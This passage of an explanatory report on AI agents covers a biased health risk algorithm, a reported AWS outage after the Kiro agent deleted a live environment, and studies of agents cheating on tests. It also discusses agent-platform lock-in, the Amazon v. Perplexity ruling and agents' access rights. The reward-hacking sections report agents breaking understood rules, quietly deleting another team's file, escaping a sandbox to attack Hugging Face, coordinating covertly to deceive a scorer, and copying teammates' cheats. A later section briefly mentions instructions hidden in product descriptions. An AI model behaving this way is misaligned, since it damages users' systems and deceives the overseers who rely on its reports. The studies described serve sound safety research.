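Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the disparity. They also cite industry estimates that this type of software scores roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. Their own findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so other programs may have had more or less bias.

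The designers had understandable reasons for using cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. It also looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy. But a program that predicted costs more accurately would still have ranked patients in the wrong order, because it would have ranked them by cost instead of health needs.

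When Obermeyer and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm so that it no longer used cost in place of need, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care disappeared. This is an example of correction after deployment, but it required researchers who had both the algorithm's scores and separate data on patients' health. Outsiders rarely have both, because companies usually keep such algorithms secret.

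Human review might not have found the problem sooner. A doctor who sees a low score next to a patient's name may take it as evidence of good health, and the bias only becomes clear when somebody compares many patients. The software only ranked people. An agent that also booked the appointments would give doctors even fewer chances to notice who was missing.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in a service that customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which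 the service ran.

Amazon rejects this explanation. A spokesperson told Reuters that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". The event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also told CRN (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool*) that AI tools were involved by coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

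If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro had a legitimate task and chose a method that ignored the customers using the service. Its instructions did not include the constraint that live systems should stay up during repairs, which an experienced engineer might have taken for granted. The remedy would be to state such constraints, block the most destructive commands and test how agents behave when a drastic fix is available.

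Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. If so, Amazon would need to narrow access for everyone, and improving Kiro's judgement would do little to prevent another outage.

Both accounts can be true, because the permissions allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to carry it out. Judging which mattered more would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same access delete live systems. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that is not a comparison of rates.

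The incident also shows how a hard limit can fail. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The same was true in another outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer and, Amazon says, affected no customer-facing service. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argued that this fits badly with the claim of simple user error. But peer review would also catch misconfigured access, so the new rule doesn't settle the dispute.

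Users often complain about agents that do too much. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public reports from users. About 43% described overeager agents, 17% described destructive actions, and 6% described agents exploiting the way their work was scored, though a report could fall into more than one category. About 3% described severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so these figures can't show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that users notice overreach far more often than cheating, perhaps because a deleted folder is easier to spot than a faked result.

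### Agents that cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. An agent that does this despite clear instructions not to is both exploiting a weak proxy and using forbidden means.

Some models break rules that they have evidently understood. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read full records of what AI models thought and did during its evaluations, and counted any action that broke the rules or exceeded the task's permitted scope. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests and then took them anyway. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

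The rate of cheating varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

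Small differences in these rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance, so choosing a different model can cut cheating a great deal. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a company whose agents did 10,000 tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating to find every day. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

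Agents trying to cheat on a test have already caused damage outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

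Human review can catch much of this if someone carries it out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent succeeded in disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final report would be much less likely to catch such behaviour than one who checks the full record of its actions.

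In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that if developers lower a model's reward during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead steer what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed, but so far the researchers have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

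### Cheating that spreads

Large systems will often have many agents that can read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to see whether cheating spreads between such agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, the test might expect 13 when the right answer was 12, so correct code would always fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Its instructions prohibited writing code just to produce the answer the test expected.

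Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence accurately described how the checks worked, but it led more agents to put passing the tests ahead of following the rule.

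When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. There is evidence for both, because agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

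This makes later correction less effective than one might expect. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them there cheated as well.

Warnings helped most when they came early. In teams where one agent had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two such messages. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

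The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

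Cheating also spread without a central record. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated reached 30% after three rounds where honest agents said nothing, but stayed at 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

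These experiments used one kind of task, in which honest work could never pass the test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating could be much less common in ordinary work. It also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. In a company with an orchestrator, the orchestrator would often decide what goes into the shared record. It could remove rejected work before other agents read it, though Vaid has not yet tested whether that would stop cheats from spreading. But if the orchestrator accepted a cheat by mistake, it would pass it on to every agent that relied on the record.

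## Does control end up with a few companies?

Thousands of companies may rent their orchestrators from the same supplier. The supplier's power over them depends largely on whether they can leave. *Lock-in* is dependence on a supplier because leaving would take too much time or money, or mean losing too much data.

### How a supplier gets ahead

Suppose the swimwear retailer's staff already use one company's software for email and spreadsheets. That company adds an agent to both programs, and the staff try it because it is already on their screens. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, gives examples of this default placement. Google can preinstall its Gemini agent on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its agent inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users. One company told the authority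 that reaching users is often a bigger obstacle for a new agent than its model's ability.

As a business's staff use an agent, it stores their conversations, their corrections and each project's rules. Its answers then fit the business better, while an equally capable rival would start with none of this information. Use also helps the supplier improve its product for everyone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may be able to train them directly on user feedback, which companies that only publish models for others to run would find hard to copy.

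The retailer then connects the agent to its stock database, accounts and payment system, and somebody has to approve each connection. An agent from the company that made the software often has an advantage here too. Several companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that outside agents can technically connect to the same office programs but don't always get the same depth of access.

Running the agents is also expensive. A developer trains a model once but pays for computing every time somebody uses it. Suppliers usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text. The authority cites research that agents may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a conventional task. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that one answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while an agent organising a complex task would cost $1.20 on average in 2026. A large company can absorb such costs for years while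 it builds a customer base, but a small one may have to buy its computing from a competitor.

That competitor is often a cloud company. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023. Some models are available only through their owner's cloud. When the French authority compared five cloud platforms in June 2026, only Google's offered Gemini 3 and only Amazon's offered Amazon's Nova models. The French host OVH offered none of the six proprietary models on the list, but it had four families of models that anyone can download.

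These advantages reinforce one another, but they don't guarantee that the companies with the most users today will end up in control. OpenAI and Anthropic both became major suppliers without owning a phone system, an office suite or a large cloud business. OpenAI was early, and Anthropic sold its models through other companies' clouds and applications. The Autorité de la concurrence also points out that agents lack the direct network effects of social media. ChatGPT doesn't directly become more useful to someone when their friends join, the way WhatsApp does. Many people and companies also use several agents side by side.

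### Moving 200 workflows

Suppose the retailer has built 200 workflows on one agent platform, including the one for disputed invoices, and a rival offers a lower price.

| Part of the workflows | What transfers | What the retailer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text | Adjust the wording, because another model may interpret it differently |
| Business records | Anything in the retailer's own databases | Check that the new agent reads them correctly |
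| Memory | A written summary, if the old platform allows one | Restore the corrections and project rules that the summary omits |
| Connectors | Those in a common format, such as MCP | Rebuild those that use the old platform's own tools |
| Permissions | The written policy on what agents may do | Issue new credentials, set new spending limits and get security approval again |
| Tests | The test cases and the expected answers | Run every test again, because the old results describe the old agent |
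| Activity records | Exported copies | Set up new monitoring and alerts |
| Staff skills | Knowledge of the work | Learn the new controls |

The retailer may also have to keep paying the old supplier until a contract of several years runs out.

Some suppliers have made it easier to transfer an agent's memory. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old agent, which writes out what it knows about them. The user copies the answer into Claude. Google has since added something similar to Gemini. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that the old supplier could block such prompts, and that the method only helps people who switch completely, not those who want two agents to share a memory.

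Connectors in the MCP format should also be fairly easy to move, though one company told the authority that the format still changes often. The company also thinks nobody has solved how to give an agent the right part of a person's permissions, especially for sensitive systems such as email and databases.

Testing may cost more than rebuilding. If a new agent completes 300 test runs of a workflow without an error, the retailer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Testing 200 workflows this way would take 60,000 runs and cost $72,000 at EY's average of $1.20 a run. If staff also spend 20 hours at $60 an hour rebuilding each workflow, checking the results and getting approvals, that adds $240,000, bringing the cost of the whole move to $312,000.

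If the rival's service is $13,000 a month cheaper, the retailer needs two years to recover the cost of switching. On a two-year contract, the old supplier can therefore charge up to $13,000 a month more than the rival without giving the retailer a financial reason to leave.

These figures are invented, and a real move could be much cheaper. A workflow that only files documents doesn't need 300 tests. Agents could also do part of the work, such as rewriting the instructions and rebuilding the connectors. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) lists lower search and switching costs among the ways AI can help competition. But an agent can't approve its own access to the payment system, so the retailer's security staff would still have to review that.

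The retailer can also prepare before it wants to leave. It could store its instructions, test cases and activity records in its own systems, and run a few workflows with a second supplier. This costs extra every month, so companies are likely to put it off.

### What the 84% figure measures

The Autorité de la concurrence opened an inquiry on its own initiative, received about 40 written contributions and published its opinion on 17 July 2026. The opinion is advisory and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law. According to its best-known figure, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026.

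The authority counts assistants such as ChatGPT as "AI agents" even when they only answer questions. The 84% comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower, and the authority took it from an article on the French news site 01net. Digital Today, a Korean news site, breaks it down into 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

It also gives their monthly users as 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. Dividing each number by the matching share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time. The shares are therefore almost certainly shares of monthly users added up across all the assistants, so somebody who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. The shares also depend on whose user counts are used. Google's own figure for Gemini in May was more than 900 million monthly users, well above Sensor Tower's.

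The 84% is good evidence that a few companies dominate consumer assistants, but it can't show who supplies the agents in factories, warehouses or power grids, or who could change their goals. A student who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as much in these figures as an engineer who works with it all day. A power company whose software sends requests straight to a model probably doesn't count at all, because nobody there opens an assistant. Google's cooling system controlled real equipment for years without any users of this kind.

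Consumer use still matters, because people who like an assistant at home may ask for it at work. The leading assistant can also lose share while the group at the top stays small. ChatGPT's share fell from above 50% in January to below 50% by the end of May, but assistants outside that group, such as Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, each had less than 5%.

### The test with 550 shopping questions

The French authority also tested how agents choose what shoppers see. Posing as shoppers, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport, then made 200 requests for specific offers with prices. The agents didn't buy anything because no agent could complete a whole purchase in France at the time.

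PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, reports that ChatGPT and Gemini differ widely in the sources they use. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the opening questions but cited it in 1.0% of its answers. Gemini's most frequent source was YouTube, at 19.4%. When asked for specific offers, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the online shop Cdiscount 62.5%, far more often than ChatGPT consulted either.

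The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant and describe only May 2026. But they illustrate a kind of power that market shares don't measure. A shop that doesn't appear on Idealo might rarely reach Gemini's users, and those users might never find out why. Shopping sites in France get less than 5% of their visitors from agents today, but the authority expects this share to approach 25% by 2030. At that level, a small change in how one supplier's agent picks its sources could determine whether a shop survives.

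### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that starting an agent business is much easier than expanding one. A start-up can rent or download a model instead of training its own. To grow, it needs access to users, good data, connections to other companies' programs and enough money for computing and legal compliance.

Renting a model also makes the start-up dependent on the model's developer. The developer decides when to update the model and what to charge, and the start-up can't repair faults itself. The two companies are often competitors, and some developers forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model.

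A government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone who was not American. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, but a European company using Fable 5 to run its warehouses would have needed a replacement at once. The US government, rather than the company or Anthropic, would have had the final say over whether its agents kept running.

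The authority's six recommendations follow from these barriers:

1. Governments should apply existing law fully, and try guidelines before writing new rules.
2. Competition authorities should watch large companies' investments in rival agent developers, the ranking of services by agents, and whether users can really choose an agent other than the default.
3. Agent developers should have fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute models, and the European Commission should consider regulating those marketplaces as essential platforms.
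4. Public bodies should help users compare agents, and should run technical tests of their own.
5. Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users switch agents without losing much information or functionality.
6. The technical standards for shopping by agents should be open, and no dominant company should control them.

The fifth recommendation would help the retailer most because it covers memory and connectors. It would help less with tests and security approvals, which make up much of the cost in the example above. The retailer would have to repeat those even if every file transferred perfectly.

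Much of the evidence behind the opinion comes from statements by unnamed companies, some of which compete with the suppliers they complain about. Their descriptions of technical barriers are specific enough to be credible, but they don't show how often customers have wanted to leave a platform and been unable to.

### Rivalry between models

Competition between model developers looks much healthier. According to the OECD, 47 developers offered language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The OECD also reports that the number of developers with a model offering the best quality for its price has grown from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually keeps this position for only a few months.

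As a result, the OECD's quality-adjusted index of the cost of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Work that initially cost $100 would now cost a little over $20 if it needed the same quality and number of tokens. But agents use far more tokens than simple assistants. If a company replaced a simple assistant with an agent that used ten times as many, its bill would roughly double despite the lower prices.

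Companies can also avoid renting a model by choosing an *open-weight* one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

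On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other measurements put the gap at more than three months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months for benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months for those with private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private benchmarks probably better indicate how models perform on new work. Raschka adds that companies may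 have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

A model that is a few months or even a year old may be good enough for a retailer that wants to reorder swimwear. Interconnects predicts that companies will increasingly choose open-weight models for repetitive automation. Once a company has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or raise their price. This also limits what closed suppliers can charge for anything an open-weight model does equally well. But the company still needs people to maintain the model and computers to run it, which it may end up renting from one of the three large clouds.

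### Does this rivalry protect customers?

Competition between models protects customers well against a developer that raises its prices or falls behind, but much less against the owner of the platform that holds their memory, connectors and permissions. The retailer's move would take two years to pay for itself, while the best model changes every few months. The old supplier might be ahead again before the retailer had finished testing the new supplier's agent. Rapid progress can therefore make customers less willing to switch, because no lead lasts long enough to repay the cost.

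The retailer could avoid this by using a platform that offers many developers' models. It could then change models without replacing its connectors or permissions, though it would still have to repeat the tests. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models and Google's Model Garden more than 200. The Autorité de la concurrence mentions the French utility Veolia, which Amazon says uses nearly all the models on Bedrock. No single developer could dictate terms to Veolia for that work, but all of it runs through Amazon.

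The OECD similarly warns that companies that own clouds, models and everyday software can weaken competition, even while model prices fall, by favouring their own products, bundling agents with them and making switching harder. Few other companies could build a rival cloud on the scale of the five largest American technology companies, which spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

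Concentration among platforms is therefore a serious risk, but it has not yet been established outside consumer assistants. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain. The French authority found that no company had yet gained a strong enough position in shopping by agents to shut others out. Businesses that already use several agents would also be harder to lock in than the retailer with all 200 workflows on one platform.

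Even a retailer that could afford to switch agents would need other companies' cooperation. The new agent would have to work with the same accounts program, payment service and supplier websites as the old one, and the owners of some of those services now sell their own agents.

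## Who decides which agents may act inside other companies' services?

An agent can't buy goggles from a shop that blocks it, or pay a bill through a bank that rejects its requests. The owner of a shop, a bank or a phone's operating system therefore has some control over which agents are useful, even if it doesn't supply any. An agent with many users also has power, because it chooses which shops they see. The competition scholars Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer distinguish the problem of services shutting out agents from that of agents shutting out other businesses.

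A company can control which agents enter its service and also supply the agent its customers use there. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, while developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. By Amazon's count, Rufus brought in nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales in 2025. If most of Amazon's customers came to rely on Rufus, Amazon would control both which agents could enter its shop and which products its customers' agent recommended.

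### How Comet shops on Amazon

The main legal test of a shop's power to exclude agents is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works when, for example, a user who is logged in to Amazon asks for goggles under $15.

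1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction on the user's computer, and the browser requests the next page.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The court found that the description matched both companies' accounts.

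Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. Amazon also has a financial interest in the dispute. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs", so their use could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, which was about $68.6 billion in 2025.

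### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet assistant was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order eight days later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

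Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had shown enough loss, so the appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all.

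On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that it probably had not, and cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person who enters Amazon's computers is the user. The court held that Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly.

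The court also feared that Amazon's theory could expose people to prosecution for using an agent, since the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

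### What the ruling left open

The ruling removed one legal means of stopping agents but gave them no right of access, so Amazon can still try to detect and block them. On 20 September, ten days after the refusal, it began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had just launched. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse.

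The message points to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left that option open, writing in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and a shop has little to gain from suing people who are trying to buy something. Closing their accounts would be easier and might deter more of them.

Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. It relies on contract law as well, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them, so new facts about how Comet works could change the result. They also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers harm done outside a contract.

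It is also unclear how the ruling applies to agents that run on their supplier's servers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse uses a virtual computer in Meta's cloud. Its requests presumably reach Amazon from Meta's machines, so Meta can't simply repeat Perplexity's argument that its servers never connect to Amazon's.

Older cases support both sides. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls a copyright case in which a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment at its customers' request. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. By that logic, a Muse user could be the one who accesses Amazon, even though the computer belongs to Meta. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets, even though,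 on Goldman's reading of the facts, the brokers operated the software. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a supplier does for its users, but there is no clear line yet between helping users and acting in their place.

### Agents that answer to their users

Even if Amazon let Muse in, Muse would still be Meta's agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that companies that dominate search, shopping and communication will by default also control the most successful agents. These companies have a head start in users and data, and they have billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. Kapoor and colleagues call their agents *platform agents*, which act in the interests of the company that runs them.

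A platform agent could favour its owner's products, or those of sellers that buy advertisements or share revenue with the owner. Search engines and marketplaces can do this too, but their users can look at other results or check another site. Somebody who asks an agent to buy goggles and sees only the receipt has nothing to compare. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales a month, 200 of them through one agent. If the agent's owner makes a deal with a rival shop, the first shop could, without the shoppers knowing, lose a fifth of its sales even though its prices and products haven't changed.

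Kapoor and colleagues propose *agent advocates* instead, which users control and which act only for them. An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform could watch what it did. It could compare sellers across many sites, block tracking and make it easier to leave a platform. To support these agents, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting to services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

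Open-weight models make this more practical, because a user can run one without renting it from a platform. An advocate on the user's own computer would also fit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning better than Muse does. However, a local agent could still act against the user's interests, for example by earning a secret commission on each sale, so users would need some way to check how it chose.

### The argument for a right of access

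An advocate agent is of little use if every shop blocks it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who are allowed to use a service should normally be free to use it through an agent. Kolt and Lazar co-wrote the paper, and Boulos works for the AI company Imbue. The paper proposes three principles.

- *Delegation.* If a user is entitled to do something on a site, there should be a strong presumption that the user's agent may do it too.
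- *Transparency.* Sites should disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why. Agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them.
- *Proportional restriction.* A site should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk. The restriction has to work, do more good than harm, and be the mildest measure that would achieve its aim.

Sites already stop customers from sharing accounts with other people, but Pattison and colleagues argue that this does not justify excluding agents. A friend who borrows an account gets something they might otherwise have paid for, while an agent gets no benefit of its own. That is true of the software, but its supplier might benefit by using what the agent sees to train models or sell advertising. The paper partly addresses this by treating such uses as outside the agent's authority, but sites would find them hard to detect.

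The Muse dispute shows how the principles might work in practice. Amazon's objections, as reported by Constantin, would not all carry the same weight.

| Amazon's objection | How it fares under the three principles | A milder remedy than a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Muse doesn't identify itself | Strong, because agents have a duty to do so | Admit Muse once it does |
| Muse appears to capture and store login details | Strong if true, because a theft could expose many accounts | Give Muse a limited key instead of a password |
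| Muse scrapes account data | Depends on whether the user's task needs the data | Limit which data Muse can read |
| Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised pages | Weak, because users may choose how they view a site | None needed |

Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. This doesn't fully answer Amazon's objection, because Meta may hold the passwords even if the model never reads them.

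On these principles, Amazon would be right to demand changes from Meta but wrong to refuse Muse unconditionally. However, Meta has a practical reason to keep Muse hard to recognise, because Amazon could use a single rule to block any agent that identified itself. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore make them easier to exclude, unless services were also required to admit them.

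### Fraud, security, cost and liability

Online shops detect fraud partly by spotting visitors who don't behave like people, for example because they send requests too quickly. That signal becomes less useful once honest customers use agents too. Identifying agents would help, because a shop could admit those with valid credentials and treat other automated visitors as suspicious. But it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over a customer's account and used it to authorise an agent, so shops would still need to check unusual orders.

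A seller could hide an instruction to agents in a product description, and an agent logged in to a customer's account might follow it. This security risk is a good reason to require the customer's approval for large orders or new delivery addresses. It is a weaker reason to ban only outside agents, because a shop's own assistant reads the same descriptions and may have the same flaw.

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that agents are costly to serve, because an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors who each load 10 pages. If a tenth of them switched to such agents, the total would rise from 10,000 pages to 29,000. Pattison and colleagues reply that most automated traffic still comes from programs that collect training data, and their proposal wouldn't protect those programs. A site could also limit how fast agents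 load pages, or charge them for heavy use.

Lost advertising is harder to deal with. The paper compares agents to ad blockers, which people can legally use, and suggests that agents could make small payments for what they read, but such payments are not yet a proven substitute for advertising. Amazon would still earn money when an agent bought something, while a free news site might earn nothing from an agent that summarised its articles. The news publishers' trade association, News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief supporting Amazon in the Ninth Circuit.

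*Liability.* An agent might order ten pairs of goggles when the customer asked for one. The shop has shipped what its system recorded, the customer didn't want nine of the pairs, and the agent's supplier may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms. The law on human agents offers a starting point, because it distinguishes acts within an agent's authority from acts beyond it. But a software agent, unlike a human one, can't be sued for exceeding its authority, so someone still has to decide whether the customer or the supplier pays. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle this, because it decided only who accessed a computer. A clear rule would help shops as well as customers, because a shop that expects to bear the cost of agents' mistakes has a good reason to block agents.

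### What open protocols can and can't fix

Some of these problems have technical solutions. OAuth 2.0, an open standard that many websites use, lets a shop's customer give a program limited access to their account without revealing the password. The customer logs in on the shop's site and approves the request, and the shop issues the program a digital key. Pattison and colleagues cite proposals to extend OAuth and related standards to agents. A key might let an agent read past orders and spend up to $50, and the shop would have a record of which agent used it and on whose behalf. The customer could cancel the key without changing the password.

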